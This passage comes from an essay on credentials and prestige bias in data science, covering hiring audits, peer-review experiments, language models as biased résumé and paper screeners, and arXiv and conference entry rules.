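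Prestige mattered more for better-paid work. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, résumés with degrees from selective public universities were 4 percentage points more likely to get a callback for business jobs paying more than $65,000. Many data science jobs pay at least that much, so employers might also favour graduates of selective universities for those jobs.

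*How do online degrees affect labor market prospects?* (2020) describes 1,891 applications from 100 invented graduates of established universities. Those with an in-person degree received nearly twice as many callbacks as those with an online degree. The article came out in February, just before the pandemic moved much university teaching online, so employers may since have become less suspicious of online degrees.

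Practical experience sometimes counts for more than the subject of a degree. In another audit, *College major, internship experience, and employment opportunities*, business degrees gave applicants no advantage even for business jobs, while an internship raised the interview rate by 14 percent. This is encouraging for people who learn by doing, but an internship is also a credential that some people can't afford to get.

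A recent experiment comes closer to AI work. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, asked 1,725 people with hiring experience in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany to choose between pairs of invented CVs for jobs as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. Some CVs mentioned no AI skills, some only listed them, and others backed them with a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company. All the applicants had degrees from universities without elite reputations, so that prestige would not affect the choice.

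AI skills raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Certificates usually added little to what applicants said about themselves, except for office assistants without a college education. For them, a university certificate in AI raised the chance by up to 25 points compared with having no AI skills. The recruiters often accepted applicants' word and wanted formal proof mainly from people who had no other. That could be prejudice against people without degrees, or a reasonable wish for more evidence about them.

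Recruiters who often used AI rewarded AI skills much more than those who seldom did, so an applicant's credibility depended partly on who read the CV. However, the applicants were hypothetical, so the recruiters would not have to work with a software engineer who had exaggerated their skills.

None of these experiments sent a self-taught data scientist's CV and a graduate's to the same employers. *Could non-career-focused online credentials make you more employable?* used invented profiles for data scientist jobs, but it tested certificates in subjects such as wine tasting and relationship building. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe their experiments, randomly varies whether an advertisement for an entry-level job requires a degree, does not mention education or welcomes people who learned their skills in other ways. This could show how many capable people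 never apply because an advertisement puts them off.

### Famous names at a computing conference

Computing researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where a committee scores each paper. In single-blind review, reviewers can see who wrote the paper, and in double-blind review they can't. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two at a conference on web search and data mining, a subject close to data science. The researchers split the committee at random into two groups of 121. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and institutions and two who could not.

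Tomkins and colleagues measured each paper's quality by the blind reviewers' verdicts. They then tested whether reviewers who saw authors' names were more likely to recommend a paper by a prominent author than another paper of the same measured quality, and reported the results as odds ratios.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A paper with a 25 percent chance of a favourable review has odds of 0.25 / 0.75, or one to three. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 2.10 means the odds rise from 0.33 to 0.70, slightly more than double, but the chance rises only from 25 percent to 41 percent (0.70 / 1.70).

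| At least one author was | Number of papers | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | A 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 81 | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 | 35% |
| At a top-50 university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 | 35% |
| At Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 | 41% |
| A woman | 219 | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 | 21% |

"Famous" authors had at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 publications overall. The result for women could be due to chance, although it became statistically significant when Tomkins and colleagues combined it with earlier studies. The result for companies is the most relevant to data science, where a well-known employer can serve as a credential. A self-taught engineer at Google would presumably have had an advantage over an equally good one at an unknown firm.

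*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that the statistical test used at WSDM can find a nonexistent bias at least half the time, even when researchers set it to do so less than 5 percent of the time. The error arises because the test relies on two blind reviews to measure a paper's quality, and these are only a rough guide. Suppose famous authors do write better papers on average. If a famous author's paper and an unknown author's paper get the same blind score, the famous author's is still more likely to be the better one. A reviewer who ignored the names might then prefer it on its merits, and the test would count this as bias. The blind reviewers' scores at WSDM had a correlation of only 0.38, so this is a real possibility there.

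Reviewers also had some choice over which papers they read. Those who saw authors' names offered to review fewer papers, an average of 19.9 compared with 24.9 for those who did not, and were more likely to choose papers from top universities and companies. A reviewer who picked a paper because she admired the author's earlier work may have been more sympathetic to it from the start. The experiment ended before the committee discussed the papers, so it does not show how many acceptances changed.

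Tomkins and colleagues summarise an experiment by Okike and colleagues in which an orthopaedics journal sent all reviewers the same fabricated paper, so differences in quality could not affect the results. The paper was supposedly by two past presidents of a leading surgeons' academy. The 119 reviewers who replied were more favourable if they could see the names, with an odds ratio of about 3.1. The names clearly made the difference, but a reviewer can't watch a surgical study take place and might sensibly trust experienced surgeons to have done it properly.

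In an older experiment, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, under false names and made-up institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". The journals recognised three as resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original, better-known names. A later experiment at a machine learning conference suggested that repeating the selection would yield only 38 to 64 percent of the same papers, so some of the eight might have been rejected even under those names.

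Tomkins and colleagues leave open whether reviewers are wrong to use authors' names. The names may give reviewers prior information that improves their overall judgement, but an unknown author with equally good work may lose out. The experiment can't show which view is right, because it has no independent measure of which papers were best.

### When a machine learning conference hid the names

ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) analysed 5,027 papers submitted before and after the change, measuring authors' prestige by how often other researchers had cited their work.

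Scores for the most prestigious third of papers fell significantly between 2017 and 2018, while scores for the rest did not change significantly. Acceptance decisions hardly changed, probably because many papers by top authors were good enough to be accepted anyway. In Fricker's terms, famous authors had received a credibility excess from their names, and there is no clear sign that unknown authors had suffered a deficit.

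The evidence that hiding the names caused the fall is only moderately strong. Sun and colleagues found no similar fall between 2018 and 2019, when the conference hid names in both years. But reviewers or authors might have changed in other ways in 2018, and a simpler analysis that assumed the same effect at every level of prestige found no significant effect. Authors could also post their papers online before review, and reviewers might have come across them there.

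Sun and colleagues also tested whether reviewers made better choices without the names. Papers rejected in 2018 received fewer citations over the following two years than those rejected in 2017. Hiding the names therefore seems to have helped reviewers pick out weak papers, which is hard to explain if prestige was giving them useful evidence. However, unusual ideas often take longer to attract citations, so the difference could also mean that reviewers became harsher towards risky work once they could no longer see that a respected researcher had written it.

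A change to the rating scale may have helped unknown authors more. Sun and colleagues found that the link between prestige and acceptance weakened in 2020, when ICLR replaced its ten-point scale with one that had four scores, though they only compared one year with the next. A reviewer can add one point out of ten for a famous author without much thought, but raising a score on the coarser scale is a large step. Employers who score interviews could also try a coarser scale.

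The less prestigious authors at ICLR knew how to write and submit machine learning papers, and many were probably doctoral students. So hiding their names is unlikely to have the same effect as hiding a missing degree from an employer.

### Language models as résumé screeners

Some employers now use large language models to sort applications. Researchers can submit nearly the same CV to a model thousands of times, whereas a human recruiter would soon notice.

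Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, asked 12 models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a résumé matched a job. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, four versions of Meta's Llama, three of Mistral and two of Yi. Iso and colleagues changed the applicants' names and swapped their colleges for Ivy League universities, historically black colleges, women's colleges or lesser-known ones.

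The effects of gender and race largely disappeared in the newer GPT, Llama and Yi models, but the effects of colleges were more persistent. Iso and colleagues found college effects in 40 percent of the 40 occupations tested with Llama 3.1, up from 20 percent with the previous version. Yet the average effects were tiny. Compared with an Ivy League university, a historically black or women's college changed Llama 3.1's rating by less than 0.04 points on average in each group of occupations, sometimes in the applicant's favour. These averages could hide larger effects in single occupations.

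Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) found a larger effect in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that included recruiting a research scientist. On a scale of 0 to 10, the models rated candidates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about 0.3 points higher than otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Changing the candidate's name from English to Spanish or Arabic had no significant effect.

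Rich countries have more prestigious universities, so Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache ran a second experiment to separate the effect of prestige from that of location. They added a prestigious university in Mexico and a little-known one in the United States. For the research scientist job, prestige added 0.16 points and a location in the United States added 0.19. A university's prestige is arguably evidence of what its graduates learned, but its country is much weaker evidence, so the location effect is harder to defend.

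In their third experiment, the candidate had published either in *Nature* or in a little-known journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. Publishing in *Nature* added about 1.9 points, far more than the university did. It also reduced the MIT candidate's lead over the Guayaquil candidate from 0.53 points to 0.15. The university thus affected the models' scores less when the CV contained stronger evidence, as it would with a fair evaluator. But a *Nature* publication is also a marker of prestige, and very few self-taught data scientists could obtain one.

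A difference of 0.3 points matters only between closely matched candidates, but a popular employer may have hundreds of them. Models that screen résumés also make mistakes unrelated to prestige. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better applicant 96 percent of the time, but many of the models were less consistent. When two applicants were equally qualified, the models often picked one anyway.

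How a CV is written can also affect the result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) varied the wording, structure and polish of CVs without changing the qualifications. These changes made the decisions of the six open models tested unstable. A graduate can ask a university careers office how a data science CV should look, but someone who learned at home may have to guess. The screener could then mark them down for style even if it ignored their education.

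### Language models as paper reviewers

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave nine language models 252 papers submitted to ICLR and changed only the details of the supposed author. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini, QwQ 32B, two versions of Llama 3.1, two Mistral models and two smaller models derived from DeepSeek R1. All nine more often gave the higher rating to the version attributed to a highly ranked university. For papers that ICLR had accepted, Gemini rated that version higher in 25 percent of comparisons and the other version higher in 7 percent. The rest were ties. For the larger Llama model, 97 percent were ties.

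Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated "soft" ratings, which average all the scores a model might have given, weighted by their probability. These favoured highly ranked universities much more often than ordinary ratings did. With Mistral's Ministral 8B, the highly ranked version won 69 percent of comparisons on soft ratings and only 4 percent on ordinary ones. They interpret this as a hidden bias. But the percentages count wins of any size, and because soft ratings were rounded to two decimal places, a win could mean a difference of a hundredth of a point.

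Two of their other tests, in which the paper also stayed the same, are closer to the situation of an uncredentialled practitioner. In one, the author was either a senior researcher or an undergraduate, and nearly all the models more often gave the senior researcher the higher rating. In the other, the author had either 100 publications at leading venues or none. Every model gave the well-published author a higher rating in at least a fifth of comparisons, and rarely did the reverse. A newcomer's work could therefore be rated lower because its author lacks credentials.

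One model-written review included the sentence "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", referring to Carnegie Mellon University. Another treated a University of Lagos affiliation as a warning about limited resources. But some reviews gave a lesser-known author the benefit of the doubt because the paper might be their first.

Models do not favour high status in every task. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), Claude, GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Llama models chose between people of different academic rank who were making requests. The odds that they picked a tenured professor were about a tenth as high when the request was for a private dataset as when it concerned sharing a CV. The order of the options also strongly affected their choices, so if a test always listed the professor first, a preference for the first option could look like a preference for professors.

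Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, examined whether such effects are unfair. They had GPT-4o-mini assess ten papers from a leading general science journal many times each, varying whether the supposed author worked at Harvard, Stanford or a little-known public university in the same state as one of them. As an editor, the model scored papers attributed to the little-known universities about 1 percent lower. As a reviewer, it recommended rejecting 7.2 percent of them, compared with 6.7 percent of those attributed to Harvard or Stanford, although that difference is statistically fragile. In the group of papers that included computer science and statistics, the editor's penalty was only 0.5 percent.

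Howell and colleagues argue that this is bias and not a sensible use of evidence. Each paper's content was the same whichever university appeared on it, so the university added no information about the work. But only the researchers knew that, because each reviewer saw just one version. A reviewer can't check whether the authors carried out a laboratory experiment carefully, so a good laboratory's name might be some reassurance. Howell and colleagues' argument is stronger for proofs and for analyses that come with their code and data, which make up much of data science, because the reviewer can check the work itself.

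They give further evidence that the model's associations are unreliable. When they asked a second OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent CVs for the same authors, it gave tenure (a permanent academic post) far more often to those at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive American institutions. A false stereotype is poor evidence, even for someone who would be entitled to use a true one. However, GPT-4o-mini may not share all the associations of GPT-4.1 nano.

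These tests of prestige used small or older models, and newer ones may behave differently. Howell and colleagues recommend removing authors' names and institutions before a model sees a paper, since telling models to be fair has worked poorly. Even that may not be enough, because GPT-4o-mini could tell from the text who wrote six of the ten papers before the researchers altered the titles and abstracts. An employer could also delete university names from CVs before a model screens them, but a self-taught applicant's CV would still list no degree.

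## Surveys, job advertisements and entry rules

Employers and reviewers can misjudge only people whose applications or work they see, and in data science most of those people are men. *Introducing Women to Data Science* (Twyman and Majchrzak) cites a 2022 survey by Kaggle, a website that offers data science courses and contests, in which fewer than 20 percent of data scientists identified as women. The survey may have missed data scientists who don't use Kaggle, and it doesn't explain why so few are women.

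### An open course on Kaggle

To find part of the explanation, Twyman and Majchrzak studied people who were still learning. In the summer of 2021 Kaggle ran "30 Days of ML", a machine learning course meant to encourage newcomers, including women. The first of its five assignments used data from the Titanic shipwreck. The next three taught Python and then machine learning at two levels, and the last was a competition for learners invited by Kaggle's staff. In September a Kaggle employee emailed a survey to more than 41,000 participants, and about 7 percent replied. The analysis covers 2,207 men and 500 women.

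Only 129 of these 2,707 learners (5%) had never written code. About a third of the learners already worked in technology, for instance as data analysts. As with the data scientists whom Goretzki's team interviewed, self-teaching mostly added to skills that people already had.

Eighty percent of the men and 71 percent of the women reported finishing all five assignments. Men and women did not differ significantly on any of the first three. On the fourth, 8 percent of the men and 12 percent of the women did not finish. The gap was widest on the fifth, a competition that learners could enter only if Kaggle invited them, which 18 percent of the men and 26 percent of the women did not finish. Some women may have given up before the competition, and Kaggle may not have invited others, but the results don't distinguish between the two.

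Twyman and Majchrzak think women were more susceptible to obstacles that men also faced, such as a sudden jump in difficulty before the fourth assignment. Twenty-one percent of the women were new to machine learning, compared with 15 percent of the men, which may have mattered most in the later assignments. But the study does not compare men and women who started with the same knowledge, so it can't show whether gender made a difference beyond preparation. Women were about as satisfied with the course as men. The researchers suggest that the women had expected less from it, although none of the survey questions they describe were about expectations.

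Almost a fifth of respondents said lack of time kept them from entering more competitions. One woman in a technology job worked ten hours a day and had only two left for the course.

The respondents had finished 4.6 of the five assignments on average, so they were mainly people who stayed. The 38,000 or so who didn't reply probably include most of those who gave up, and the gap between men and women could be larger or smaller among them. The survey did not examine whether anybody doubted a woman's ability, so it is not direct evidence of testimonial injustice. It does suggest that an open course can leave women with fewer completed projects to show an employer.

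### Race, gender and graduate school

Graduate school is a more conventional way into data science. In *Waking up to Marginalization*, Monroe-White, Marshall and Contreras-Palacios (2021) used national data on master's and doctoral students in the United States in information systems, computer science, mathematics and statistics. They calculated an "institutional parity score" for how well each field represents people by race, ethnicity and gender.

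A parity measure generally compares a group's share of the students with its share of a wider population. Looking at race and gender together can reveal gaps that don't appear in separate counts. For example, if half of a country's people are women and a tenth are black, a statistics department with 50 women and ten black students out of 100 matches the population on both measures. It would still match if all ten black students were men, even though the department would then have no black women.

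Monroe-White and colleagues call low representation a "public value failure", meaning that neither markets nor public bodies provide something that society values. They argue that it shuts people out of data work and the wider information economy. They also want discussions of the field to cover technicians and specialists as well as the people who design AI systems, which would include more of the people whose work has low status.

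Everyone in these datasets was already studying for a graduate degree, so the scores provide little direct evidence about practitioners without credentials. A count of students also cannot separate the effects of fees, poor schools, admissions decisions and personal choice. But the scores are relevant to Anderson's argument about unequal access to credibility markers, because they measure which groups are studying for the degrees that employers may ask for.

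### From the advertisement to the hire

The wording of a job advertisement only partly reflects how much a degree matters to an employer. If 100 companies delete the words "degree required" and 95 of them go on hiring only graduates, a researcher who counts advertisements will conclude that 100 companies have opened up, when payroll records would show that only five have. A company may also ask for a degree out of habit and then hire someone without one who sent in an impressive program.

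To find out whether a change of wording opened the occupation to more people, researchers would need records of who applied and whom the company hired, before and after the change. The trial in the AEA RCT Registry that varies the requirements in an entry-level advertisement should help show how wording affects who applies.

### Getting onto arXiv

Research publishers are more open than employers about whom they admit, because they usually post their rules. A publication can also make up for a missing degree by giving a self-taught data scientist something to show an employer who can't judge her code. ICLR, the machine learning conference that began hiding authors' names in 2018, says peer review serves partly to communicate credibility to non-experts and to help institutions allocate jobs and grants.

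Researchers in mathematics, physics and computing have long shared papers before peer review mainly through arXiv, a free-to-read online repository. Its moderators are volunteers with the highest degree in their field. They check whether a paper meets scholarly standards and is in the right category, but they don't peer-review it.

An author who is new to a subject on arXiv needs an endorsement before posting. Until January 2026 an academic email address was enough, Gault (2026) reported in 404 Media. Now most newcomers have to find an established author in the same field to vouch for them. Endorsers must have posted a certain number of papers in the field within the last five years. They don't have to check that the work is correct, but they should know the author or see the paper, and should refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the subject.

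The change made the system more equal in one respect, because a new doctoral student, who could previously get in on her email address alone, now needs an endorser, as a self-employed analyst already did. But arXiv suggests asking somebody you know personally, such as a thesis adviser, which the analyst doesn't have. She can look up recent papers on her topic and see which of their authors can endorse, but arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of them. If the few she writes to ignore her, she can't appeal, because there has been no decision.

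Some authors can still get an automatic endorsement, which in mathematics requires both an institutional email address and a claim to an earlier paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*. If a university lecturer and a self-employed programmer write a paper together and a third author posts it, the lecturer can qualify automatically for her next paper but the programmer can't, although they have the same record. arXiv is giving weight to an affiliation that tells it very little more about their work.

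An independent researcher's *Open Letter* (2026) makes the broader complaint that arXiv's endorsement system has a "structural disparate impact", meaning that a rule written for everyone burdens some groups much more than others. The researcher proposed that arXiv provisionally accept papers from people without endorsers and review them itself. According to the letter, the researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied, "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but its argument is close to Anderson's account of structural injustice.

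Endorsement is defensible because an endorser who has read the paper knows something about the author's competence, whereas an academic email address proves only that an institution gave someone an account. The system therefore checks understanding to some extent, but only after the author has persuaded a busy stranger to read the paper.

Small administrative rules can also depend on affiliation. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, takes submissions through the website OpenReview. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) warn that authors without an institution may wait a couple of weeks for the site to verify their profiles. They published this reminder on 15 October and recommended opening an account by 16 October. Authors who know about the wait in time can still submit, but a first-time author working alone is the least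 likely to know about it.

### The flood of AI-assisted papers

The people who run arXiv tightened its rules because they had too many papers to check. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post otherwise critical of arXiv, notes that submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold over those two years.

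The growth also makes authors harder to judge. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, points out that a proof or a long argument used to take months, so its author usually knew where it was weak. The effort was also some evidence of competence. He asks whether, now that AI has made such work easy to produce, people will go back to trusting reputations and track records when vetting the work is impractical. If they do, authors without a reputation or a track record will lose credibility even without any increase in prejudice against them.

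Several of arXiv's recent rules don't depend on who the author is. Since October 2025, according to *Attention Authors* (2025), computer scientists have had to get review articles and position papers through peer review elsewhere before posting them. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, who requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist, an error a professor can make as easily as a newcomer. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that after the year, banned authors must get their work accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they post it.

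On 1 October 2026 arXiv also limited everyone, in every subject, to two new submissions a calendar month and three active ones at a time. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up much of the moderators' time. As a result, careful authors could wait days or weeks. Some of those authors are presumably newcomers with one good paper, who would benefit from a shorter queue.

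Few people working alone could write more than two careful papers a month, so the cap should rarely affect them. It is still somewhat unequal, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns to submit. Five colleagues could post ten papers a month with all five names on each, while a lone author can post two. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a newcomer with no colleague to warn her that a paper is too thin may use half her monthly allowance on a rejection.

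Avasthi objects that how much science enters the record now depends on how many hours volunteers can spare. She argues that someone working with AI and automated experiments can get from a question to a result in days, and that people still choose the questions. Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, adds that an overloaded repository doesn't show that more publishing is bad. A theory developed over a weekend with a chatbot may be wrong, as may any other theory. He wants readers to be able to see the status of each contribution, and he wants AI to help authors check their work before they ask other people to check it.

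Hahnel's proposals would suit people without affiliations well, because a visible record of checks could partly replace a university's name as a sign of credibility. But they would take time to build, and the moderators already have a queue.

### One paper for new authors

The AI conference ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before, according to figures collected by STOC, a conference on the theory of computing. ICLR responded by limiting submissions according to authors' records. Each author may submit only one paper none of whose authors qualifies as a reviewer, which the organisers describe as a limit for people who have never published at a major AI conference. Everyone else may appear on up to 20 papers.

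The organisers give evidence for treating these papers differently. About 20 percent of submissions to the previous conference had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. Since ICLR's reviewers can't see authors' names, prejudice against unknown people is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Reviewers might still have marked papers down for lacking an insider's style, as the interviewers in the statistical office might have marked down a self-taught applicant.

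ICLR therefore has much the same reason for caution as an employer who knows that graduates are more often competent. Its organisers say they don't want to "gate-keep based on academic qualifications", and this is fair as far as degrees are concerned. The limit applies to a chemistry professor who has never published at a major AI conference, but not to a self-taught programmer who has. The organisers also acknowledge that many papers without a qualified reviewer were excellent. But a newcomer with two excellent papers still has to hold one back, so reviewers can't assess it.

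The limit on established authors is much looser. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before, and the organisers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to so many. They kept the limit high partly to protect junior members of large research groups, who may have no say in which papers their supervisor joins.

A newcomer can also avoid the limit by adding a qualified reviewer as a co-author. The organisers worry that some reviewers will offer their names for papers they did no work on, and ask people to report such offers. A newcomer who accepted one would get a second paper reviewed, but would have to share the credit with a better-known person who hadn't earned it.

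### Explaining a paper on video

The organisers of STOC write that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. A correct paper is therefore no longer good evidence that its authors can explain it, and a conference needs speakers who can answer questions. For 2027, each author may appear on at most five papers, and every paper must come with a video in which an author explains it. Authors may use AI if they disclose it. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its public list for 2027 contains 1,665 papers.

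The video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author, who can record it on Zoom with a whiteboard. STOC asks authors to explain their main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the hardest technical steps. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. A self-taught author who understands her proof can meet this requirement as well as a professor. The video resembles the work sample in the invented hiring example.

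However, a talk reveals an author's accent, race and confidence. Goldman's warning about practised debaters applies here. The organisers won't judge production quality, but STOC lets reviewers reject a paper solely for a poor talk, without considering its technical merits. That could be harsh on a nervous speaker with a sound proof. Reviewers might guard against this by asking her a few written questions before rejecting the paper.

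STOC also shows reviewers the authors' names, partly because authors should stand behind their work, though ICLR achieves this by revealing the names after review. STOC's other reason is that open names make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, and an author who appears on video could hardly stay anonymous anyway. STOC's reviewers may still favour famous authors, as those at WSDM seem to have done. STOC's rules therefore test authors' understanding but also make their standing more visible.

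The organisers did remove one obstacle. Their original STOC call for papers required authors to post each paper on arXiv before the deadline, so a newcomer would first have had to find an endorser. Under the later rules, the organisers post the papers themselves.

### Two authors under the same rules

These rules affect people differently depending on whether they check an author's standing or understanding. One unpublished author might be a self-employed analyst who has written one sound paper and knows nobody in the field. Another might be a doctoral student who has used AI to generate three papers she can't explain.

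| Rule | Analyst with one sound paper | Student with three papers she can't explain |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv endorsement | Must persuade a stranger | Can ask her supervisor |
| arXiv monthly cap | No effect | One paper waits until next month |
| OpenReview verification | May wait a couple of weeks | Probably little or no wait |
| ICLR limit for new authors | No effect | No effect if a qualified supervisor is a co-author |
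| STOC video | Can show that she understands her work | Risks rejection |

The student's supervisor ought to refuse to endorse or co-author work that she doesn't understand, and many supervisors would. But endorsement and verification hinder the analyst more, although she is the better researcher of the two, and only the video is likely to favour her.

Checking what an author understands takes much longer than checking their standing. Watching a 20-minute video for each of STOC's 1,665 submissions would take 555 hours, or five to six hours for each of its 99 committee members. arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, and watching a video for each would take more than 13,000 hours a month from volunteers who are already behind. A repository of that size could still offer the video as an alternative for authors who can't find an endorser, so that moderators would need to watch videos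 for only a small share of papers.

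## Counts of papers and datasets: which problems and knowledge AI takes up

An analyst who can't find anyone to endorse her paper on arXiv loses a chance to build a reputation. Other people lose something too if she had studied a problem that nobody else would have noticed. Excluding people also excludes problems only if four steps hold, and any of them could fail.

Suppose few people who have lived in homeless hostels go on to build AI systems. People who have always had settled homes build a model for detecting benefit fraud, and they miss something a former hostel resident might have noticed, which is that the model treats frequent changes of address as suspicious. The model therefore keeps flagging hostel residents. Each step in this example needs its own evidence.

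| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Certain people are missing | A count of who does the work, compared with a suitable population |
| They would have chosen other problems or noticed other facts | A comparison of what they and current practitioners choose or notice, given the same money and data |
| The people present do not make up the gap | A check of whether current practitioners have found the same facts by research or by asking |
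| Research and data are skewed as a result | A measure of the skew, and a reason to think that exclusion caused it |

### Who writes the papers

Researchers have mostly counted authors by country. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (2021) cites a ranking of countries by their 2020 publications at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. None of the top ten countries was in Latin America, Africa or Southeast Asia.

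*Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) counted first authors by country in 692 publications on bias in AI. Researchers in the United States were first authors on 337 (48.7 percent). Researchers in India, which contributed more than any other country in the under-represented regions, were first authors on 20. The American share rose to 58 percent for papers on general definitions of fairness and general methods of reducing bias, which researchers in medicine and other fields then borrow.

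Definitions borrowed from one culture may not fit another. Shrestha and colleagues point out that many people in Western countries see direct eye contact as a sign of confidence, whereas people in Japan can find it disrespectful. Software that scored job interviews partly on eye contact might work equally well for American men and women and still misjudge Japanese applicants.

Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices 'marginalised in AI Ethics'* (2025) reports a larger study of AI ethics, led by Abdullah Hasan Safir, of nearly 6,000 publications from 1960 to 2024. Of the top 50 institutions, 44 were in Europe or North America, four in Australia and two in Asia. None was in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East or North Africa. Safir and his co-authors call this a distributive epistemic injustice, which Coady defines as an unfair division of epistemic goods. They argue that experts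 in rich countries make their expertise look legitimate by citing one another and working together.

Ranking institutions can exaggerate such a gap because it overlooks researchers spread across many small universities. Shrestha and colleagues found that authors in India, Japan and Singapore were visible in counts by country but not in rankings of institutions. The term "Global South" is also hard to apply consistently. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners, whose definitions ranged from certain regions of the world to places with a colonial legacy. Under the colonial definition, an Indigenous community in Canada might belong to the Global South, though its nearest university would count as North American.

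The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes accepts that few publications in prestigious AI ethics journals discuss non-Western countries, but he doubts that this matters as much as Safir's team thinks. He writes that academics who publish in these journals assume they are defining a new political order, but "nobody put them in charge". If he is right, the imbalance is still unfair to the authors it leaves out but has less effect on the systems that companies build.

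None of these studies counts people without credentials. A lecturer in Nairobi with a doctorate may be missing from the rankings yet be well respected at home. A self-taught programmer in California who has never published is also missing, but a comparison of countries can't show this.

### What absent people might notice

Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers did much to develop, gives a reason to expect that absent people would have different ideas. It holds that people with little power are sometimes better placed to see how a society works, because they have to deal with rules and habits that others can ignore. Sandra Harding, one of its best-known advocates, argues that a study describes reality better when researchers take account of the social context and the prejudices beneath it, as van Geene, Goncalves and colleagues explain in *Reclaiming data science for just geographies*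 (2026).

The virtual reality developer who saw white hands instead of her own fits the theory well, and so do the migraine patients whose most urgent fears their neurologists had missed.

Critics reply that a social position doesn't guarantee a better view. Members of a marginalised group disagree with one another, and poverty or poor schooling can make it harder for people to see the causes of the problems they suffer. A hostel resident knows that the benefits office has accused her of fraud, but she may not know that her change of address triggered the accusation. Critics also ask how anyone could establish which position gives the better view without already trusting one of them.

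Standpoint theorists generally answer that people have to achieve this insight by comparing experiences, as Carmita Wood and the women she met with did, and that it may help with some questions and not others. Researchers could test this modest version by giving the same benefits data to 20 former hostel residents and 20 data scientists, asking both groups to list possible errors, and checking every suggestion against the case files. If the former residents found real errors that the data scientists had missed, the theory would have passed a fair test on that subject. The theory applies less to a self-taught programmer from a wealthy family, because lacking a degree doesn't by itself give someone a different view of society.

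There is some larger-scale evidence that researchers in different places choose different problems. Shrestha and colleagues sorted their papers into five topics and tested whether the mix varied among 11 countries. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 if every country has the same mix of topics and 1 if country and topic are as closely linked as they can be. With five topics and 11 countries,

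V = √(χ² / 4n),

where n is the number of papers and χ² measures how far the actual counts are from the counts that an identical mix would produce. The result was 0.23, a weak to moderate association. For example, Chinese researchers were first authors of about 17 percent of the papers on language models, but of just over 1 percent of those on general fairness.

That difference could come from the researchers' outlook, but Chinese and American researchers also have different funders, employers and governments. Seventeen percent of the papers on recommender systems also had Chinese first authors. These systems suggest products and videos, so large online companies have an obvious interest in them. To show that the researchers themselves make the difference, a study would have to compare researchers with similar resources.

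### What influential papers value

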